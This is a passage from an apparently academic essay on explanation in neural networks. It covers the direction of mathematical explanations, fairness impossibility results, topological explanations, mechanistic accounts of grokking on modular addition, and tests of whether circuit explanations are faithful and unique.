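Mathematical explanations also face the problem of direction that we met with the flagpole and its shadow. Lange's *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013) describes a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Lange calls this explanation distinctively mathematical because it shows that her failure was more inevitable than any causal law could make it. Many explanations use mathematics without being distinctively mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of the 75-year period of Halley's comet, where the mathematics keeps track of causes.

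Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, reverse the example. Suppose Mary has just divided her strawberries equally among her three children. Since 23 isn't divisible by 3, she didn't have 23. This deduction uses the same arithmetic, but the equal division doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. Craver and Povich argue that equations have no direction, so facts about the world have to supply it. In this case, the size of the portions depends on how many strawberries she had, not the reverse.

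Likewise, we could calculate the refused customer's income from the score, but the score would not explain it. Baron and his co-authors, like the philosophers Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi, answer that a change in the input determines the output, whereas many different inputs could produce a given change in the output. Lange (2019) rejects this answer in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*. According to Buijsman, Lange argues that the ambiguity disappears once we add enough detail. For example, if three children each got 7 strawberries and 2 were left over, there were 23 to begin with.

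Buijsman adds that the software that produces counterfactual explanations fills in this detail by design. It takes a desired output and a measure of distance, and returns the nearest input that gives this output. With straight-line distance on the plot of income against debt, the zero-score point nearest the refused customer is an income of 41,500 euros and a debt of 25,500 euros. By this measure, "had the score been zero, the customer would have earned 41,500 euros" is true, but it still doesn't explain what anybody earns.

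Buijsman's own solution is to use the order in which a program runs. The data must exist before training can use them, and the input before the network can calculate an output. If somebody changes the output during a run, the input stays as it was. This seems right to me for a single network, as long as "order" refers to which values the program uses to calculate which others, rather than when it calculates them. A program for our exclusive-or network may calculate h1 before h2, although h2 doesn't depend on h1.

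This solution also relies on the network being a program and not just a function. The function that doubles a number consists of pairs such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), and we can't tell from the pairs whether somebody doubled the left number or halved the right one, whereas a program does one or the other. Buijsman is willing to settle the direction by the causal order in actual computers, which concedes something to Erasmus and colleagues.

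The solution doesn't cover explanations that cite a theorem about all classifiers, because these don't concern the steps of any particular program. Buijsman's examples are the information bottleneck theory of why large networks don't overfit and the conflict between definitions of fairness. He accepts that the direction of these explanations must come from elsewhere. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, looks for it in the theoretical context in which someone offers the explanation.

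### What no classifier can do

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag borrowers who will default. In group A, 50 percent of borrowers default, and in group B, 20 percent. These are the groups' base rates. In both groups the classifier flags 80 percent of those who default (its true positive rate) and 20 percent of those who repay (its false positive rate). That sounds even-handed, but for 1,000 borrowers in each group we get:

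| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and default | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but repay | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

A flag is much less reliable in group B. To see why, we can write the result in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is right = (defaulters / repayers) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

For group A the odds are 1 × 4 = 4, a probability of 80 percent, and for group B they are 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. The formula doesn't include the classifier's internal workings, so the result would be the same for a billion-weight network, a list of rules or a clerk using intuition with the same error rates.

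The bank could make flags equally reliable by reducing the false positive rate in group B to 5 percent, since 1/4 × 80/5 is also 4. But then borrowers who repay would be four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed more generally in 2017 that if base rates differ, a classifier can't have equally reliable flags, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, except in special cases such as a classifier that never flags anyone who repays.

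Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem in 2016, about classifiers that give each person a probability. They require calibration, which means that of the people in either group who get a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent do default. They also require that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that repayers do too. Call these averages m1 and m0. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so

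p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0 = p, or p(1 − m1 + m0) = m0.

If this holds for both p = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the bracket must be zero. Then m0 is 0 and m1 is 1, so the predictions must be perfect.

In summarizing Kleinberg and his co-authors, Buijsman replaces calibration with an equal chance of being flagged. Our classifier also fails this different requirement, because it flags 50 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B. People who argue about whether "fairness" is possible need to say which definition they mean.

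Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. If auditors find that the error rates are equal but flags are less reliable in one group, they don't need to search the weights for the reason. But the constraint doesn't explain why this classifier has equal error rates rather than equally reliable flags. To explain that, they would have to look at its training and the cut-off the bank chose.

If the base rates had been equal, the bank could have met all of Chouldechova's conditions at once, so here too we have a useful counterfactual that doesn't require false arithmetic. The direction of explanation is harder to account for. We can calculate group B's base rate from the reliability of its flags, but that reliability doesn't explain why 20 percent of the group's members default. The order of execution doesn't explain the direction either, because the base rate needn't be a value in the program.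 Craver and Povich's answer works better, since facts about people's lives make them default, not the reliability of a flag.

### Explaining by shape

*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) proposes another kind of non-causal explanation. Topological properties are those that stay the same when a shape is stretched or bent, such as its number of holes. The term also covers patterns of connection in a network. Rabiza adopts a test from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a thing has topological property F explains why something has empirical property G if both facts are true, if G would have been different had F been different, and if citing F answers the question asked.

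His simplest case comes from the researcher Chris Olah. Class A consists of the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B of those from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with one unit per hidden layer can't separate them, however many layers it has. A standard unit's output only rises or only falls as its input grows, and so does the output of a chain of such units. A cut-off on the final output therefore splits the number line into a left part and a right part, but class A lies between the two parts of class B. Two units in the same layer are enough. One switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a number belongs to A if only one is on.

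This is a good explanation, and its conclusion is about as inevitable as the one in the strawberry example. Rabiza generalises it too far when he infers that data with n dimensions need n + 1 units. If class B had only its right-hand piece, one unit would be enough. The explanation also depends on the type of unit, since a single unit whose output rose and then fell could pick out the middle.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Rabiza discusses work by Gabrielsson and Carlsson on networks that classify images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them. After training, the filters in the first layer detect edges at every angle, and they form a loop when arranged by similarity. Networks with a clearer loop tend to generalise better. Gabrielsson and Carlsson also fixed the first layer of a network to an ideal loop, trained the rest on handwritten digits, and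 tested it on photographs of house numbers, where it did substantially better than networks with random or freely learned filters.

Rabiza counts this among the clearest evidence, but notes that nobody tested the effect of removing a learned loop. I would add that the experiment changed more than the topology. A loop of filters that detected nothing useful would have the same topology, so the benefit may come from the edge detectors.

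Rabiza considers the objection that most studies in this area report only correlations. He largely accepts it, and calls many of his cases "candidate explanations". But he replies that a mathematical proof can support a counterfactual as well as an experiment can, as in Olah's example. It is also hard to change a network's topology without changing other things.

Another objection is that these topological explanations are mechanistic explanations under a different name, because adding a unit changes the mechanism too. Rabiza answers that topology provides the explanation even in mixed cases, and that different questions may call for different kinds of explanation. But he says this holds only if the topological property makes a difference, and researchers have yet to establish that for most of his realistic cases.

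## What does a mechanism tell us that the formula does not?

Researchers have made the most progress in mechanistically explaining small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Since 2023, several groups have analyzed such networks and disagreed about what they found, so we can compare different accounts of the same task.

### Adding on a clock

If we place the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30 degrees apart, then 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

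A network can store each number as a point on the circle, whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. So 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 becomes (0, −1). School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

This is the point at 60 degrees. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between c and this point, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. For any a and b modulo n, the score is

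score(c) = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

where the frequency f is the number of times the numbers 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle. So far f has been 1. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos 30° = 0.87, so the lead is only 0.13 and a small error could reverse it. With a frequency of 5, each number is 150 degrees from the next, so neighbours end up far apart. A network can use both circles and add the scores:

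| Candidate answers | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, by 1.0.

### Finding the clock in a trained network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this procedure in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer has an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by a hidden layer of ordinary units. They trained theirs to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right and nearly all others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through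 the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The network learned its circles in training, and Nanda and colleagues found them with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The weights that encode the input numbers contained only six frequencies of significant strength, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sum of the clock scores for these five frequencies accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores.

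They then removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each removal made the loss much higher. Removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When they deleted the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the hidden layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3 percent.

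### What follows from the clock

We could have calculated all of these outputs from the weights, but the clock account shows us things about the network that would be hard to see in the weights.

For example, the score depends only on a + b − c, so the right answer wins by the same margin for every pair. The seven rows of the table above are therefore enough to check all 144 sums on a twelve-hour clock. This also explains why a network that uses the clock for its training pairs gets the other pairs right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest that a network has a kind of "principled understanding" when a compact circuit replaces memorised facts in this way.

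The account also lets us answer what-if questions without running the network. With frequencies 1 and 5, the network's most likely mistake is to be off by two, but if we remove frequency 5, it is to be off by one.

Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to study training. They measured how well partly trained versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies and without them. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed, but its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay (a part of training that constantly shrinks all weights) removed what was left of the memorised answers. So the clock had been forming for thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. However, these measurements require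 knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would come.

Other researchers have used the account to speed up training. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani add a penalty that favours solutions that use few frequencies, and report training up to three times as fast. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks designed to allow only such solutions, to try to skip the memorisation phase.

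Someone who has the weights may still miss the mechanism by looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the choice of Fourier transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 2 = 3² by 6 = 3³, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵ = 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If we arrange the numbers by exponent rather than by size, multiplication becomes addition on a clock with six positions. With a Fourier transform suited to this arrangement, the weights again contain only a few frequencies.

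*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a quite different type of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

### Averaging instead of adding angles

The clock procedure has to multiply coordinates, as in cos α cos β, and the attention step can help with that. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers with attention fixed to average the two inputs.

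The midpoint between 5 and 9 on our circle is (−0.43, −0.25). This lies in the direction of 210 degrees, which is half of 420, so a network can find the answer by doubling the angle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the midpoints nearest to that line form two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm. Its score has an extra factor:

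score(c) = |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.5 for 5 and 9, but zero for any two opposite numbers. This is a serious weakness, because opposite pairs with different sums have the same midpoint. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 and 11 sum to 4, and 4 and 10 sum to 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Extra frequencies don't help on this clock. With an odd frequency the two numbers are still opposite, and with an even one the candidates c and c + 6 get the same score. Zhong and colleagues used n = 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard.

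The two accounts therefore predict different behavior in a network stripped down to a single circle. A network that uses the pizza algorithm should fail on pairs with particular differences, but the difference should not matter to one that uses the clock. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a network with fixed attention and the clock pattern in an ordinary transformer. In the stripped-down fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for 75 percent.

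But the complete network may look different. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained networks of the fixed-attention type and found that the clock formula fitted their scores better, with 98 percent against 86 percent. They traced this to a weaker wave of twice the main frequency in most hidden units. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(2πf(a − b)/n) · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

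For opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11 with f = 1, the term's first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so the term helps most where the pizza score is zero. The network therefore uses the pizza algorithm with a correction that makes its output look like the clock algorithm's, and someone who only compared the formulas with the outputs would have picked the wrong mechanism.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good fit can be weak evidence of whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The researchers generated artificial scores with each algorithm's formula and fitted them with the other's waves. The fit explained 81% of the variance in both cases. Other statistics did distinguish the algorithms. Adding pizza waves to a clock fit explained a further 19% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, but at most 0.12% in the scores of the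 networks they had trained. In those networks, the score of the right answer also depended very little on a − b.

So these networks don't use the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula doesn't fit them especially well either. It explains only 57 percent of the variance in the scores of their standard network. Yet when Sager and colleagues fitted the formula to the training pairs and used it in place of the network, it classified every other pair correctly. Whether 57 percent is good enough depends on whether we want to explain the network's choices or its exact scores. (How to test such accounts in general is the subject of the next section.)

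Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, question the whole distinction between the clock and the pizza. They examined the inputs to the hidden units, including in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, the inputs to the units of one frequency formed a disc, as we would expect from averaging. They conclude that the clock's sum of angles does not occur naturally at this stage. This doesn't refute the evidence from Nanda and colleagues that the hidden layer's output contains the sines and cosines of the sum, because the dispute is about where in the network the angles get added.

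Networks that received the two numbers through separate inputs had a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which preserves both angles. The networks of Sager and colleagues also have separate inputs, which may be why they show no sign of the pizza algorithm.

### One procedure or several?

Two attempts to find a common procedure start from the mathematics of groups. A group is a set of operations that we can chain together and undo, such as turning a clock hand or shuffling cards. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the clock procedure to groups in general using representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that chaining two operations means multiplying their matrices. The proposed network multiplies the matrices for a and b by the inverse of the matrix for c, then adds up the diagonal entries of the result to get the score. The clock score is a special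 case, because the matrices for a clock are rotations, and the diagonal entries of a rotation through an angle θ add up to 2 cos θ.

This is not a good example of explanation by unification, because in 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues found a different procedure, based on cosets, in networks trained on permutations (reorderings of a list). A smaller group inside a larger one divides it into equal-sized classes called cosets. On a twelve-hour clock, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 form a coset because they all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

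Another way to add 5 and 9 modulo 12 is to use cosets. Divided by 3, 5 and 9 leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2, which allows 2, 5, 8 and 11. Divided by 4, they leave remainders of 1 and 1, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2, which allows 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that this works whenever the modulus n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1.

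The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no such factors. McCracken and colleagues, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. For example, if two waves are centred on 2, the one with frequency 1 is high at 1, 2 and 3, and the one with frequency 5 is high at 2, 7 and 9. Neither set is a coset, but 2 is the only number in both. McCracken and colleagues call such sets "approximate cosets" and interpret the clock, the pizza and the exact coset procedure as versions of one algorithm.

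They also prove how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random and gives them equal weight. To get a lead of more than δm from m frequencies with a probability of at least ρ, it suffices that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 113 and nine for n = 10,000. The number grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, written O(log n). McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in trained networks for many values of n, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely.

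The more abstract account may explain more than the clock account, even though it is less specific. It leads to the question of how many frequencies a network needs, which the clock account left open. It also fits the observation that networks trained with n = 66, which is not prime, preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, although a clock could use others.

But part of the account's generality comes from its definitions. An approximate coset can be a run of almost any length, and McCracken and colleagues remark in their proof that every wave-shaped unit satisfies their theorem about cosets. Once we know that the units are wave-shaped, saying that they respond to approximate cosets adds little. The theorem about the number of frequencies concerns sums of random cosines, and someone who preferred the clock account could have proved it too. McCracken and colleagues also started with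 a stricter hypothesis, that networks use exact cosets where they can, and loosened it after finding that networks often learned only one suitable frequency.

The abstract account also leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, so we can't use it to predict which sums a pizza network is most likely to get wrong. It still seems to be the better explanation of what differently wired networks have in common, but it is incomplete even as a general account. A network with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of its inputs uses about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a learned encoding reduces this to a handful.

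### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

In the pizza algorithm, a layer of ReLU units has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that it does by running every possible input through it, but the earlier accounts did not explain how the layer doubles the angle.

Yip and colleagues found that each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, given by an angle φ called its phase, and outputs zero for midpoints on the opposite half of the circle. The weights that carry its output to the candidate answers form a wave with a phase of 2φ. If there were infinitely many such units with evenly spread phases, their contributions would add up to an integral. Writing k for 2πf/n and leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, it is

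∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock score, multiplied by 2/3.

A real network has finitely many units, and each one adds a rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. With only four units at evenly spaced phases, the total for the right answer should be 0.67, but it can be anything from 0 to 1.57, depending on a + b. With eight units, it is always between 0.60 and 0.79. This explains why a network needs several units for each frequency and why their phases have to be spread out, neither of which follows from the pizza algorithm itself.

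In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent on average. They also proved an upper bound on this error without trying every input, but the bound was much looser, at 48 to 70 percent. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The pattern is common but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks trained in the same way, every unit not dominated by a constant had matching input and output frequencies. The phases were roughly evenly spread in 54 of those 100.

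### Why training finds waves

Training could instead produce a network that memorises its training pairs, or one whose units each mix many frequencies. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers one explanation for why training favours this mechanism over memorisation. The generalising circuit produces higher scores than memorisation does with weights of the same overall size, so weight decay favours it.

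*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why each unit uses a single frequency in terms of the margin, which is the smallest lead that the right answer has on any input, for weights of a fixed total size. In a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input, a unit's contribution to the average lead is proportional to a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of the frequency's strengths in the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights. The squares of all the strengths have a fixed total, which we can set to 1. If a unit uses only one frequency, each strength is 1/√3 and the product is 0.19. If it divides everything equally between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√6 and the two products add up to only 0.14, so the unit contributes more by using one frequency.

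Morwani and colleagues prove that every network with the largest possible margin consists of such single-frequency units, if it has at least 4(p − 1) units, where p is the prime modulus. The proof assumes training on all pairs and an unusual measure of the size of the weights. With ReLU units and the usual measure, their trained units were nearly, but not exactly, single-frequency. They also prove that such a network uses every frequency, which would mean 56 for p = 113, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The theorem therefore explains why a unit has one frequency rather than a mixture, but not why that transformer has so few.

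It also doesn't explain why a given unit has frequency 14 rather than 15. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by following the training. Each unit starts with random weights, which contain all frequencies at different strengths. They prove, in a simplified model of training, that these frequencies compete within each unit. The frequency that starts out strongest, and whose output phase is closest to twice its input phase, grows fastest and comes to dominate. This explains why two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with different frequencies in the same unit.

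They also examined how the units work together in a trained network with p = 23 and 512 units. All 11 frequencies were present, and the phases within each frequency were almost evenly spread. Each unit's signal is unreliable, but this arrangement makes the errors cancel, much as in a majority vote.

Training also affects how many units take part. Sager and colleagues changed the training of a 256-unit layer so that every unit received a learning signal of the same size. The effective number of units, estimated from their output weights, rose from about 154 to 254. The algorithm stayed the same, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell by about two percentage points. The number of units in a circuit therefore reflects how the network was trained as well as the task of addition.

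### The accounts at Marr's levels

We can arrange these accounts by Marr's three levels: what a system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical or numerical form that procedure takes.

| Account | Level | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo n | Computational | What does the network compute? |
| Approximate remainders (McCracken and colleagues) | Disputed | What do differently wired networks have in common, and how many frequencies do they need? |
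| Group representations (*A Toy Model of Universality*) | Algorithmic | How could the same steps work for other groups? |
| Clock and pizza (Nanda and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues) | Algorithmic | By which steps does this network score answers, and which sums are hard for it? |
| Numerical integration (Yip and colleagues) | Between algorithmic and implementation | How do ReLU units double an angle? |
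| Circuit size (Sager and colleagues) | Implementation | How many units carry out the procedure? |
| Largest margin (Morwani and colleagues) | Outside the three levels | Why does each unit use one frequency rather than a mixture? |
| Competition between frequencies (He and colleagues) | Outside the three levels | Why does this unit have this frequency rather than another? |

By Marr's definitions, McCracken and colleagues give an abstract account at the algorithmic level, because it specifies steps: choose some frequencies, find the approximate cosets that contain the answer, and see where they overlap. They call it an algorithm themselves, but place it at the computational level. At that level, networks that use the clock, the pizza or a memorised table of all the answers are the same, because they all add.

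The last two accounts in the table explain where the mechanism came from. Marr's levels describe a finished system, so it is not obvious where its history fits among them. Margin maximisation comes closest to the "why" at Marr's computational level, because it connects the solution to a goal. But that goal belongs to the training procedure, and a network with a smaller margin could add just as correctly.

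## How can we tell whether a mechanistic account is true of the network?

Some of the rival accounts of how a network does modular addition fitted its outputs well but described its steps incorrectly. To choose between such accounts, we need to test their descriptions of the steps.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It could sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or it could count how often each number occurs and reject the list if any number is missing. Both procedures give the right answer for every list, so we can't tell from the answers which one the network uses. But halfway through, one procedure has produced a sorted list and the other a set of counts. Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers of both kinds by hand in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

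Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate values in an explanation match the network's activations (the numbers its units output) at each layer, for a given range of inputs. If a network sorts by some other method, an explanation that it sorts by counting would be behaviourally faithful, because its outputs match the network's, but not explanatorily faithful.

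They also claim that each network has a single ideal account of this kind, its "ur-explanation", which describes the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They adapt the argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if our best theories kept making accurate new predictions but were far from the truth. Likewise, they argue, it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted a network's activations layer after layer without roughly matching the network's ur-explanation. This is a reason to believe a successful explanation, but it doesn't show that only one could succeed. If two incompatible explanations predict the activations equally well, the argument supports both.

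### Testing the exclusive-or network

An explanation may mention a sorted list, but a network contains only numbers, so we need a way to translate between the two. We can see how this works in our exclusive-or network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2.

One explanation is that h1 computes P ("at least one input is 1"), h2 computes Q ("both inputs are 1"), and the output is "P and not Q".

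The simplest test is circuit error, the share of inputs for which a circuit running on its own gives a different output from the whole network. If we remove h2, the remaining circuit outputs h1. This matches the network on three of the four inputs, but on (1, 1) the circuit outputs 2 instead of 0, so the circuit error is 25 percent. Circuit error measures only behavioural faithfulness.

A second test is whether the mapping from activations to the explanation's variables is consistent. It is consistent if we get the same result whether we run the network's next step and then translate, or translate first and then run the explanation's next step. Let P be true if h1 is above 0, let Q be true if h2 is above 0, and read y as "yes" if it is above 0.5. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. The network's next step gives y = 0, which translates to "no". If we translate first, P and Q are both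 true, so "P and not Q" also gives "no". The two orders also agree for the other three inputs.

A rival explanation also passes. It has the same P and Q, but its last step is "exactly one of P and Q is true". The two explanations give different outputs only when P is false and Q is true, which never happens in normal use, because whenever both inputs are 1, at least one is.

We can create that situation with an interchange intervention, which swaps part of the network's internal state between two inputs:

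1. Run the network on (1, 1), called the source, and record that h2 is 1.
2. Run it on (0, 0), called the base, but set h2 to the recorded 1. Since h1 is still 0, y = 0 − 2·1 = −2, which we read as "no".
3. Make the same swap in each explanation, taking P from the base (false) and Q from the source (true). "P and not Q" gives "no", like the network. "Exactly one of P and Q" gives "yes", so the rival is wrong.

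Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the explanation and the network agree. For swaps of h2, the first explanation is right for all 16 pairs of base and source, and the rival is right for 15, or 94 percent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score below 100 percent as a measure of how closely an explanation approximates the network. But the rival scores 94 percent even though its last step is wrong. In large networks researchers can only try a sample of swaps, and even with only 16 possible swaps, ten swaps each chosen at random would probably miss the error.

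These swaps come from the theory of causal abstraction, in which an explanation is a correct abstraction of a network if interventions on the explanation have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is an early application. A variable in the explanation may correspond to a combination of units, such as the sum of two, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns which combinations of activations to swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the general form, in which one translates the activations into new variables, makes the swap there, and translates back.

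The tests can rule out an explanation even if it gets every output right. For example, exclusive-or can also be written as "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1". A network that worked this way would have to compute whether x1 is on and x2 is off. Our hidden units can't represent this, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. If so, the explanation is identifiable, a term statisticians use for quantities that the available data determine uniquely. The researchers used networks small enough to check every possible explanation, starting with one that had learned exclusive-or using two hidden layers of three units.

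Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively and found 85 circuits with zero error. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", with a consistent mapping. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidates in the same network and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The test therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where.

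One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. A circuit in another exclusive-or network has 24, which Méloux and colleagues list in full. The first unit computes "the inputs are not both 1" in half of them and "neither input is 1" in the other half. Both readings are possible because the unit's activation is high for (0, 0), lower when one input is 1, and lowest for (1, 1). A cut-off of −0.003 gives the first reading, and a cut-off of 0.321 gives the second. Some of the 24 differ only in the gate assigned to the last unit, like our "P and not Q" and "exactly one of P and Q".

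So the large totals partly reflect small differences between interpretations, and a stricter test would remove some of them. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or in that second network, and the swaps ruled out all but the four that had a perfect mapping, which still left more than one possible formula.

They then trained many networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy, counting only networks in which they found a valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

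Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that performs more tasks has less unused capacity. The result is mildly encouraging for explaining language models, which perform many tasks.

### From toy networks to language models

A single counterexample, even from a toy network, shows that passing these tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. But we can't infer from toy networks how many explanations a large network has. Logic gates have only four different inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added in training, and with so few cases different algorithms can easily agree. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers had only three units each.

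The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 units from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step.

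Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common were each enough to change the answer. Yavuz also split the cases by the model's confidence in its original answer, choosing the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with lower confidence and in 4 of the other 13. Showing that one group of units can change the answer therefore doesn't rule out that another group can too.

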